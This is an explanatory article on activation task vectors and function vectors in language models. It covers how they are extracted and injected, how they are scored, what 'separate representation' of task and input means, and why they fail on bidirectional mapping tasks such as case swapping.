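# Limits of activation task vectors on complex, compositional and multi-step tasks

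## How a task vector is extracted, injected and scored

A task vector is a list of numbers copied from a language model while it processes examples of a task. Inserting the vector into the same model makes it do the task on a new input without the examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) described such vectors at about the same time. Their methods work well on short word-to-word mappings, such as a country to its capital or a verb to its past tense, but weaken or fail on tasks whose rule depends on the input, tasks made of several parts and tasks that need many steps. These failures bear on a larger claim encouraged by the early successes, that a language model represents a task separately from the material it applies the task to.

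*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gave "task vector" a different meaning, the change in a model's weights when it is fine-tuned on a task.

### What the model does with a prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable model will continue with "light" without being told that the task is to give opposites. Here "dark" is the query, the new input that the task applies to. The example is shortened from an illustration in Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*.

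The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the arrows count as tokens too. Every token passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 80 in the largest Llama 2. At each layer each token has a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents this one token at this one layer. In GPT-J the list is 4,096 numbers long. A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it, and for the last token of the prompt the sum looks like this:

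$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that processes each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, so any information about "hot" and "cold" in the last arrow's hidden state got there through them.

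After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token, an arrow, into a probability for every possible next token. Information about the rule therefore has to reach that arrow. Successive layers could each draw on the examples again and contribute part of it. Or the model could gather the rule into one hidden state about halfway through the layers and use that to produce the answer. If so, a researcher should be able to extract that hidden state and use it elsewhere.

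### Overwriting a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues set out to show that the model gathers the rule in one place, which they expressed as $T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$. The left side is an ordinary run of the model $T$ on the examples $S$ and the query $x$. On the right side, a first stage $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the examples into a vector $\theta$, and a later stage $f$ produces the answer from the query and $\theta$ alone. The procedure has to enforce this separation, because in an ordinary run attention heads can feed information about the query into the last arrow's hidden state as it forms, and the later layers can still attend to the examples.

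When a prompt for the task "give the opposite" ends in "dark →", the hidden state at the last arrow may hold a lot of information about "dark" as well as the task. The experimenters therefore use a dummy query, a word whose answer they never score. In this example "dark" can be the dummy; their own diagram uses "Plum" in a prompt about the colours of fruit and vegetables. They run the model on the whole prompt, stop after some layer $L$, and copy the hidden state at the last arrow as the task vector. The dummy query still affects this vector, but any trace of "dark" doesn't help with the next word. They also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query altogether, and accuracy was poor.

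The model then gets a zero-shot prompt, "big →", which contains a new query word but no examples. It runs as usual up to layer $L$, where the experimenters replace the arrow's hidden state with the stored vector and let the remaining layers finish. If the model outputs "small", the transfer has worked. The upper layers can still attend to "big", but not to "hot → cold", because that example is not in the prompt. The choice of token in the arrow's position hardly matters, since its hidden state is overwritten at layer $L$.

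Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by experiment, since the theory doesn't determine it. They tried each layer on a development set, which is data held out for such choices, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. In LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer.

The test covered 18 tasks in four groups (letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar, factual knowledge) and seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Averaged over tasks, models with the injected vector kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or the vector, they got 10 to 20% right.

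Accuracy varies widely around these averages, even among tasks this simple. In GPT-J, the vector for "next letter" scored 100%, compared with 86% for real examples, but the vector for converting a capital letter to lowercase scored 46%, compared with 100% for examples. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model in the set, translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples and 26% from the vector. Some tasks hardly test the method. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with no examples and no vector, presumably because it tends to copy the first item anyway.

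Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the model follows an injected vector when the prompt contains examples of a different task. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

### The function vector: adding the output of a few heads

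Todd and colleagues first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average, at layer 12 of GPT-J, to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt. The model then produced antonyms with 24.3% accuracy. This suggested that the average contained information about the task, but the accuracy was low enough that they looked for a cleaner version. A hidden state is the sum of everything the lower layers have added at that position. Only attention heads can bring in information from the examples, so the part that matters for the task should be in the output of some of the heads.

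The search goes as follows. For each task $t$, they collect prompts with ten examples each that the model answers correctly, 100 per task, and average the output of every head at the last token. Call the average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Next they spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. The antonym prompt becomes "hot → down, up → cold, dark →": the same words in the same layout, but with no rule left to learn. Now the model is less likely to find the right answer, and the question is which heads can repair the damage. They run the model on the spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with its stored average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ goes up:

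$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

This quantity is called the causal indirect effect. Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ after the spoiled prompt, and $:=$ marks the replacement. Averaging the effect over 25 spoiled prompts per task and over all tasks gives each head a single score.

The scores are small. The best head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average, so no head carries the task alone. But a few heads stand well clear of the rest, and they are largely the same from task to task. Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, where the benefit of adding more begins to level off for most tasks, and the top 100 of 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. With $\mathcal{A}$ now standing for this selected set (a different use of the letter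 from the equation above), the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads stays fixed for a given model. What differs between the antonym vector and the French vector is only the averages.

To inject the vector, they add $v_t$ to the last token's hidden state at one layer, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 in Llama 2 70B). Because $v_t$ combines head outputs from several layers, they also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer, which worked about as well.

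The effect of injecting the vector drops steeply about two thirds of the way through the network and is close to nothing in the last layers. If the vector simply pushed the word "big" towards "small", it ought to work just as well near the output. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a computation in the layers above, and they use antonyms to support this. If adding a fixed vector $v$ were enough to turn any word into its opposite, then hot + $v$ = cold and cold + $v$ = hot. That would mean hot + 2$v$ = hot, so $v$ would have to be zero. The antonym vector is not zero and works in both directions, so the layers above must be doing something other than passing on a sum.

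### What changes between overwriting and adding

A task vector can be injected by overwriting the arrow token's hidden state at layer $L$ or by adding to it. Overwriting discards whatever information the arrow had gathered by that layer, including anything about the new query, which the upper layers must then retrieve again from the query's own token. Adding preserves the hidden state but leaves open how strongly to scale the vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared adding the same function vector twice with adding two different vectors for the same task, and for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses addition, defining the injected state as the zero-shot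 hidden state plus the task vector.

Results on GPT-J, which both groups used, show how much the method can matter. Overwriting a hidden state at a well-chosen layer preserved most of the accuracy on most tasks. Adding an averaged hidden state at layer 9 reached only 9.5% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 5.5% with no vector. The two experiments also differ in word lists, prompt format and choice of layer, so the gap can't be attributed to adding alone. It is still a reason to be careful with any report that "task vectors fail" on some task, since a different layer or injection method may change the result. Davidson and colleagues found that the function-vector procedure generally carried over to Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OLMo-2 models, but the customary one-third depth was a poor place to inject in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

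### The early scores and the filter behind them

Function vectors became known through results on six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming a country's capital, translating English to French, changing present tense to past, and changing singular to plural. Todd and colleagues tested each vector on zero-shot prompts and on prompts with shuffled examples.

| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, vector added | Shuffled examples, no vector | Shuffled examples, vector added |
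|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The zero-shot columns report the harder test, because shuffled examples still show the answer format and the kind of word expected, which on some tasks is enough for the model to guess the answer. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on a handful of tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and matching athletes to their sports.

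For these percentages, Todd and colleagues scored only the queries that the model already answered correctly with ten examples. The ten-example score on that subset is therefore 100%, and the vector's score is the share of those correct answers that it recovers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 queries right from examples, and the vector gets 45 of those 60. The reported score is 75%, but accuracy over all 100 queries would be 45%, plus any of the other 40 that the vector gets right. This gap can be larger on tasks where the model is weaker. When Todd and colleagues scored all queries in GPT-J, however, the results on these tasks stayed nearly the same, with slight drops on a few.

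The filter is justified because it keeps the model's own failures from being counted against the vector. But similar selection earlier in the procedure narrows the evidence. The averages include only correctly answered prompts, and a task counts towards the ranking of heads only if the model, given ten examples, does better than guessing the most common answer. GPT-J could not pick the alphabetically first word in a list better than chance even with examples, so that task was dropped before anyone built a vector for it. The headline scores therefore come from tasks that the models of 2023 could manage, and they are weak evidence about harder ones.

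When an answer runs to several tokens, Todd and colleagues check only the first. Given "South Africa" and the capital-city vector, the token whose probability rises most is "Pret", which would be counted as Pretoria whatever tokens followed. The exception was tests on running text, where they let the model write five or ten tokens and then looked for the answer. A first-token score can be harsh as well as lenient. With the French vector, the model got "wolf" wrong, although the probability of "lou", the start of "loup", had risen more than that of any other token.

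Injection can succeed even if the model doesn't rely on these heads when it is given real examples. To test whether it does, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, replaced the output of the function-vector heads with an average taken across tasks, which removes task-specific information. They did this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and accuracy with ten examples fell substantially. They also disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many researchers had thought these heads were the main mechanism behind in-context learning. But when heads that belonged to both groups were left intact, disabling the induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads. Function-vector heads therefore matter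 to ordinary in-context learning, at least on tasks of this kind, and they matter more in larger models.

In the original papers, both groups acknowledge limits on the tasks they tested. Todd and colleagues call their 40-odd tasks "relatively simple" and do not offer function vectors as a complete account of in-context learning, though they found that sums of vectors sometimes perform a combined task. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers. They said that models can also learn arithmetic reasoning from examples, which their experiments did not cover, and that such cases might need a more elaborate set of parameters than one vector.

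## What it means for task and input to be represented separately

In the equation that Hendel and colleagues proposed, the answer is $f(x;\theta)$. The task vector $\theta$ can't change with the query $x$, and $f$ can't use the examples except through $\theta$. The equation doesn't specify how $f$ combines $\theta$ with $x$, so the task and the query can interact in any way once $\theta$ is in place. It also doesn't specify how the last arrow's hidden state represents the task and the query in an ordinary run.

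Researchers who call a task "separately represented" may mean any of at least five claims, some stronger than this equation and some weaker. To state them, let $h(t,x)$ be the last token's hidden state at a fixed layer when the examples show task $t$ and the query is $x$, averaged over different choices of examples. Let $v_t$ be a task vector for $t$.

| Claim | What has to hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
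| Decodable | A simple classifier can tell $t$ from the hidden state | Train the classifier on some prompts and score it on others |
| Transferable | Injecting $v_t$ into a zero-shot prompt makes the model do $t$ on the new query | Compare accuracy with and without the vector |
| Additive | $h(t,x) = m + a(t) + b(x)$ for every task and query | The four-cell test, explained below |
| Invariant | $v_t$ stays the same when the query, format or surrounding text changes | Extract it under different conditions and compare |
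| Composable | Injecting $v_s + v_t$ makes the model do the combined task | Inject the sum and score the combined task |

Each claim is about a particular layer, and it may hold halfway up a model and fail near the top.

### Finding the task and using it

Decodability is the easiest of these to establish. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that maps vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours close. The vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* followed a small transformer through training and found that tasks became separable in its hidden states as the model got better at them. In pretrained Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, cleaner separation was also associated with higher accuracy.

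A task can be decodable without being transferable. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for the antonym task and 0 for the French task, and no later layer uses that number. A classifier would identify the task every time, but injecting the number into another prompt would not change the output.

A vector can also transfer when a simple classifier can't identify the task, if "simple" means linear. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state with a threshold. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. For one task it is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for another it is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on an irrelevant formatting detail. If the later layers multiply the two numbers, they get 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, so every one of these vectors transfers. But no straight line separates the two tasks' points. A classifier with a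 hidden layer could tell them apart, so a claim that a task is or isn't decodable should specify the kind of classifier.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a related gap in real models. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, building each vector by subtracting the average hidden state without examples from the average with examples. To see what the model already had available, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, injecting the vector worked more than 10% of the time, even though the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in no more than 10% of cases at any layer. The opposite pattern occurred in only three combinations. The title needs some care, because a small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded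 in five of the ten.

But the lens was used to test for the answer ("small"), not the task ("give the opposite"), in a prompt that had no vector in it yet. The result is good evidence that a vector can bring out an answer that the output step could not have found beforehand. It doesn't show whether a classifier could have identified the task.

### The same vector from different prompts

Strict invariance would require every prompt for a task to produce an identical vector. Nobody expects this, so researchers measure how much the vectors vary. In Hendel and colleagues' LLaMA 7B experiment, vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This is enough for a classifier to tell the tasks apart, but it is weaker than invariance. The examples and the dummy query both varied, so we can't tell from the distances how much each contributed to the variation.

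Vectors from different formats can also have the same effect without being the same vector. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and injected the vector from each template into prompts written in the others. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the tasks that worked best fell by less than 10 percentage points when the template changed. But once the task was known, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in how well one worked in place of the other. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because every template contains a word that reveals the task.

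### The additive formula and the four-cell test

Additivity is a more exact claim. It requires the hidden state to be a sum of a constant, a part that depends only on the task and a part that depends only on the query:

$$h(t,x) = m + a(t) + b(x)$$

Whatever is left over after subtracting the best such sum is the interaction, the part that depends on the particular pairing of task and query. To check for one, take two tasks and two queries, which gives four hidden states, and compute

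$$h(t_1,x_1) - h(t_1,x_2) - h(t_2,x_1) + h(t_2,x_2).$$

If the formula holds, this is zero, because $m$, both task parts and both query parts cancel. For additivity to hold over a larger set, it must be zero for every pair of tasks and every pair of queries.

Here are some made-up hidden states of two numbers each:

| Task and query | Additive | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| opposite, "big" | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |
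| opposite, "hot" | (9, 3) | (9, 3) |
| French, "big" | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| French, "hot" | (6, 7) | (6, 4) |

In the additive column, changing the query from "big" to "hot" adds (2, 1) under both tasks, so the test gives (7, 2) − (9, 3) − (4, 6) + (6, 7) = (0, 0). In the other column, the same change adds (2, 1) for opposites but (2, −2) for French, so the test gives (0, −3).

Averaging won't reveal the difference, because the average state for "opposite" is (8, 2.5) in both columns. A researcher could take it as a task vector in either case. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) defines a task vector in much this way, as the average hidden state for one task minus the average over all tasks, after a long context. Such an average exists for any set of hidden states, so computing a task vector, and even showing that it transfers,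 is no evidence that the states it came from were additive.

Real hidden states never give exactly zero, so Yan and colleagues measure the share of the variation between the cells that comes from the interaction. For the right-hand column above, it is about 10%. The calculation is the same as in two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for separating the effects of two factors. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) had already split hidden states in a similar way, with a token's position and its context as the two factors.

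The additive formula describes how a task combines with a query. It places no condition on how the vectors of different tasks relate to one another, so "additive" in this sense does not imply "composable", though both involve sums. Suppose the task parts are (1, 0) for "capitalise", (0, 1) for "take the last item" and (−3, 2) for "capitalise the last item". Each can combine additively with any query. But the two simple task parts sum to (1, 1), which is far from the vector for the combined task, and the later layers may not produce anything useful from it.

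Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, measured several of these properties in the same hidden states. Their models saw one of four nonsense words ("baf", "teq", "zir", "dru"), chose left or right, and received feedback. Occasionally a hidden context switched and all the correct responses reversed. A model that infers the switch from one mistake can respond correctly to the other words before seeing them under the new rule. In the sessions where Llama and Qwen models made this inference, a linear classifier identified the context 86.2% of the time. It still reached 85.0% when trained on two of the words and tested on the other two, so what it had learned about the context carried over to new words.

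If the states had been additive, switching the context would have shifted the hidden state by the same vector for every word. Zeng and Wang compared the directions of these shifts using a parallelism score, which is 1 if all the shifts are parallel, and got 0.495. Noise lowers this score, so it isn't a clean measure of the interaction, but 0.495 is far below 1 for something a classifier can find so reliably. The shifts from one word to another scored 0.966 across contexts. The two scores may well reflect the same interaction, since the four-cell difference is the same whether it is computed from the context shifts or the word shifts. An interaction of a given size can dominate a small shift between contexts but have little effect on a large shift between words.

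### Keep case or swap case

A model can also need the combination of task and input to answer correctly, even when its hidden state separates the two perfectly. One example uses two tasks on single letters. "Keep case" returns the letter unchanged, and "swap case" turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Swap case is a bijection task, meaning that it combines a mapping with its inverse. Here $t=0$ means keep case and $t=1$ means swap case, while $x=0$ means a lowercase input and $x=1$ an uppercase one.

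| | Lowercase input ($x=0$) | Uppercase input ($x=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ($t=0$) | lowercase | uppercase |
| Swap ($t=1$) | uppercase | lowercase |

The output is uppercase when exactly one of $t$ and $x$ is 1, a function called exclusive or. Given only the task or only the input's case, the output could still be either case.

Now suppose the hidden state is additive and a linear readout has to choose the case, giving uppercase when its score is positive and lowercase when it is negative. A weighted sum of an additive state is itself a sum of a task part and an input part, so the score has the form $\alpha(t) + \beta(x)$. The table then requires

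$$\alpha(0)+\beta(1) > 0, \qquad \alpha(1)+\beta(0) > 0,$$
$$\alpha(0)+\beta(0) < 0, \qquad \alpha(1)+\beta(1) < 0.$$

Adding the two conditions in the top line gives $\alpha(0)+\alpha(1)+\beta(0)+\beta(1) > 0$. Adding the two in the bottom line requires the same sum to be less than zero, so no choice of weights can satisfy both lines.

One nonlinear step is enough to get round this. The formula

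$$y = (t+x) - 2\max(0,\; t+x-1)$$

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, as required. The small networks inside each transformer layer are made of steps like $\max(0,\cdot)$ or smoothed versions of it, so a transformer can keep task and input neatly apart at one layer and combine them at the next. Todd and colleagues' argument about antonyms pointed the same way.

Yan and colleagues prove a general version. Given $K$ tasks and $V$ tokens whose vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a network with one hidden layer of $K \times V$ units can map an additive state to any chosen output for each task-token pairing. Each unit computes $\max(0, [\text{task matches}] + [\text{token matches}] - 1)$, where a bracket is 1 if the match holds and 0 if not. It is therefore on only for its own pairing, and the network works as a lookup table. The proof shows that this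 is possible, but real models must do something more economical, because independence needs a hidden state with at least $K + V$ numbers and GPT-J has 4,096 for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

A model may represent a task separately from the input even when the task's rule depends on the input. If a task vector fails to transfer on such a task, that alone doesn't rule out separate representation, because the failure may occur in the later step that combines the vector with the input.

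### Neurons that respond to pairings

Neuroscientists met the same problem in the brain. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to a stimulus differently depending on the task, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines this as an interaction effect, meaning that the response to a combination of features is not the sum of the responses to each feature. A neuron with this property fails the four-cell test, but a neuron that simply adds the effects of task and stimulus passes because its mixed selectivity is linear.

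The unit $\max(0, t+x-1)$ from the case example has nonlinear mixed selectivity because it is active only when the task is "swap" and the input is uppercase. A linear readout that receives this unit's output $n$ along with $t$ and $x$ can compute the exclusive or as $t + x - 2n$. The usual argument for the usefulness of such neurons is that they let a linear readout produce outputs that it could not produce from separate task and input signals alone. It is less clear how much the brain relies on them. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both brain areas named in its title.

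In a language model, the step from the final hidden state to the next-token scores is linear apart from a rescaling. A model that gets all four keep-or-swap cases right should therefore have an interaction in its hidden state by the last layer, even if its middle layers are perfectly additive. Zeng and Wang's task has the same structure, since the correct response to a word reverses with the context. They took the hidden states just before the response, when the model may already have been working it out, which would help to explain the low parallelism. Still, when they trained models with an objective that rewarded parallel shifts, the models inferred the new context in 43.2% of sessions, up from 16.2%.

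### Where the interaction appears

If a model represents task and input separately at first and combines them later, their interaction should grow with depth, but only on tasks that require combining them. The small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch fit this prediction well. One learned sequences of rolls from biased dice, where each die is a task and the last roll doesn't affect the next. The interaction accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation between cells at any layer. Another learned Markov chains, where the next token depends on both the chain and the current token, so the model must combine the two. The interaction's share over its six layers was below 0.1%, then 0.4%, 1.9%, 12.5%, 42.0% and 51.2%. A third learned linear regression, where the answer is a product of task weights and input, and its interaction rose from below 0.1% to 11.7%.

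Yan and colleagues interpret the late rise in the Markov model differently. When they added the model's output scores as a further factor, the scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction. They conclude that the rise is a by-product of computing the prediction rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. The distinction matters little for this task, because the correct prediction depends on the pairing of chain and token, and the output scores therefore reflect that pairing. Under either interpretation, the hidden states are nearly additive in the middle layers but not in the last layers.

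The additive formula also assumes that the task and the current input together determine the hidden state. Yan and colleagues built a counterexample by hiding strings of balanced brackets among random tokens. Whether a bracket closes an earlier one can depend on the whole string so far. At positions where the matching bracket was far back, knowing the string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation. A sum of one task part and one input part has no term for this dependence on earlier brackets.

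*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at interactions in pretrained models. Its prompts describe a conference scheduled between January 13 and March 13, then say this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to supply. January and March are the single example, the gap between them is the rule, and May is the query. Llama-3.1-8B had the correct month among its top three choices 85.4% of the time.

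They ran every combination of three months and split the last token's hidden state exactly into an average, a part for each month alone, a part for each pair and a part for all three. The gap between the two example months can't show up in the parts for single months, because January alone is compatible with every gap. It has to be in the part for that pair, and they found it there, arranged by size of gap.

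To find out which parts the model used, Arora and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing the interaction between the example months hurt accuracy most at layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, accuracy fell when they removed the three-way part, which by then was arranged by the correct answer. When they instead kept only the average and the interaction between the example months, accuracy held up to about layer 17. The last token's hidden state no longer contained anything about the query, but later layers could still get that information from the query's own token. So for a few layers, the model seems to have something close to Hendel and colleagues' $\theta$, a rule represented separately from the input it applies to, and it combines the two shortly afterwards.

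The hidden state contained equally orderly patterns for the other pairs of months, each made up of an example month and the query month. A classifier could have read the differences between those months fairly easily, but removing the patterns barely changed the accuracy.

Arora and colleagues then replaced the interaction between the two example months with the corresponding interaction from prompts about hours of the day. This recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing the original. The rule was an interaction between the two example values, but it was separate enough from the query and the subject matter to work when moved from hours to months.

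## Tasks whose rule depends on the input

When the task is to swap a letter's case, the input letter determines whether the model should uppercase or lowercase it. Dong and colleagues built eight bijection tasks of this kind, mixing examples in both directions in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each query still has exactly one right answer. Llama-7B swapped the case correctly every time with ten examples in the prompt, but only 55% of the time when a task vector replaced the examples. Separate vectors for "to uppercase" and "to lowercase" scored 91% and 99%.

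Dong and colleagues had predicted this failure from a conjecture about what a task vector contains. They first called it the Linear Combination Conjecture, then renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to the conjecture, an injected vector acts as a single demonstration, or example, that the model has distilled from all those in the original prompt. One example can convey "make it uppercase", but not a rule that runs in both directions.

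### One example blended from many

The theory describes a model far simpler than Llama. It has attention layers but not the small networks between them, and its attention is linear, meaning it omits the softmax, which turns similarity scores into weights that add up to one. Inputs and outputs are lists of numbers. Every task is a linear mapping $y = Wx$, where the matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model must estimate $W$ from the examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$.

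When each input shares a token with its output, and the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the best one-layer model of this kind answers a query $x$ with

$$\hat y = W'x, \qquad W' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top = \frac{1}{n}\,YX^\top,$$

up to a scale factor. Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the example inputs and outputs as columns. The product $x_i^\top x$ measures how similar the query is to the $i$-th input, so the model adds up the example outputs, weighting each by that similarity. Since $y_i = Wx_i$, the estimate $W'$ is $W$ times $\frac{1}{n}XX^\top$, which approaches the identity matrix as $n$ grows. With enough examples, the model recovers the mapping.

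Real prompts have an arrow between input and output, so Dong and colleagues also analysed examples made of three tokens, with a list of zeros as the arrow. They found a solution in which the first layer joins each input to its output and fills each arrow with a weighted sum of all the examples. The hidden state of the last arrow is the task vector. It holds $X\beta$ in one half and $Y\beta$ in the other, where $\beta$ is a list of weights, one per example. The task vector therefore has the same form as an ordinary example, with $X\beta$ as the input and $Y\beta$ as the output.

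A zero-shot prompt with this vector injected therefore looks to the next layer like a prompt with one example. The estimate becomes

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top,$$

again up to scale. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take, and this matrix has rank one. Whatever the query, the answer is $Y\beta$ multiplied by a number.

The theorems behind this show that a linear model with such weights can be at a point where training essentially no longer changes it, but they don't show that training must lead there. The arrows also don't make the linear model more accurate, since it reaches much the same error on prompts without them. Dong and colleagues found a benefit only when they randomly dropped tokens during training, in which case the blends act as backup copies of examples that might be dropped.

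Llama-7B shows some signs of the same process. Dong and colleagues traced how information moves between tokens using saliency maps, which combine each attention weight with its effect on the error. Information flows mainly from each example to its own answer token, and then from all the answer tokens to the final arrow. The second step comes just before layer 13, the best layer for injection. When they altered the examples one at a time, changes to later examples affected the task vector most, much as the linear model with dropped tokens predicts. These observations support the idea that the arrow collects something from every example. They are weaker evidence that it collects a weighted sum of inputs and outputs, because the arrow would also have to attend to the answers if it were collecting a more abstract description of the rule.

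### Why one example can't describe a swap

Suppose that a rank-one matrix $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, with neither of them zero. All outputs of $W$ lie along one direction, and both $x$ and $y$ are outputs, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x,$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Both cases are possible, with $W = xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ for the first and its negative for the second.

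Take $x = (1,0)$ and $y = (0,1)$, which are neither equal nor opposite. Sending $x$ to $y$ makes the first column of $W$ equal to $(0,1)$, and sending $y$ to $x$ makes the second column equal to $(1,0)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns point in different directions, so the matrix has rank two and no single blended example can produce it.

Let $(1,0)$ stand for "lowercase" and $(0,1)$ for "uppercase", and take the two examples "a → A" and "B → b". Used separately, they give the matrix above (up to scale), and the swap works. Blending them instead, with weights of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, gives the input $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the output $(0.4, 0.6)$. A lowercase query then gives $0.6 \times (0.4, 0.6) = (0.24, 0.36)$, which correctly favours uppercase. An uppercase query gives $0.4 \times (0.4, 0.6) = (0.16, 0.24)$, which also favours uppercase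 and is wrong. Other positive weights may favour lowercase, or neither, but the choice never depends on the query, so the model should be right about half the time.

### What happened in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues extracted each vector from prompts with ten examples and overwrote the arrow's hidden state with it, as Hendel and colleagues had done. They reported the score from the most accurate layer, which if anything overstates the vector's performance. The last column of this table, which is not their result, gives the score expected if the vector carried no information about direction, so that the model went the right way half the time and was then as accurate as with the one-way vectors.

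| Task | First direction, vector | Reverse direction, vector | Both, ten examples | Both, vector | Both, if direction were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / A | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| English / French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% | 39% |
| English / Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| English / Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% | 41% |
| go / going | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% | 48% |
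| go / went | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% | 47% |
| go / gone | 82% | 65% | 55% | 33% | 37% |
| dog / dogs | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% | – |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% | – |

The coin-toss column and the vector's actual scores both average 42% over the eight bijection tasks, although single tasks differ by up to 14 points. The errors on letters also fit the coin-toss account. Dong and colleagues report that the model with the vector could produce the correct letter but failed to distinguish uppercase from lowercase. So the vector seems to leave the model able to find the counterpart of a letter or word, but to give it little usable guidance about which direction of the mapping to apply.

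Llama-7B does poorly on some of these tasks even when given examples, which makes part of the table hard to interpret. On "go / went", the model scored 98% and 99% from examples in the separate directions, so choosing the direction at random would give about 49% on the mixed task. With ten mixed examples it scored 52%. The model had hardly learned the two-way rule from examples, so there is no reason to expect a vector to carry it. The clearest evidence comes from case, "go / going" and "dog / dogs", where the model did much better with examples than it would by choosing the direction at random.

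Even so, weak learning from examples can't explain the whole pattern. On the eight bijection tasks, the vector kept 51% to 67% of the accuracy that the examples gave. On the single directions, it kept at least 84%, except for turning "gone" into "go", where it kept 69%.

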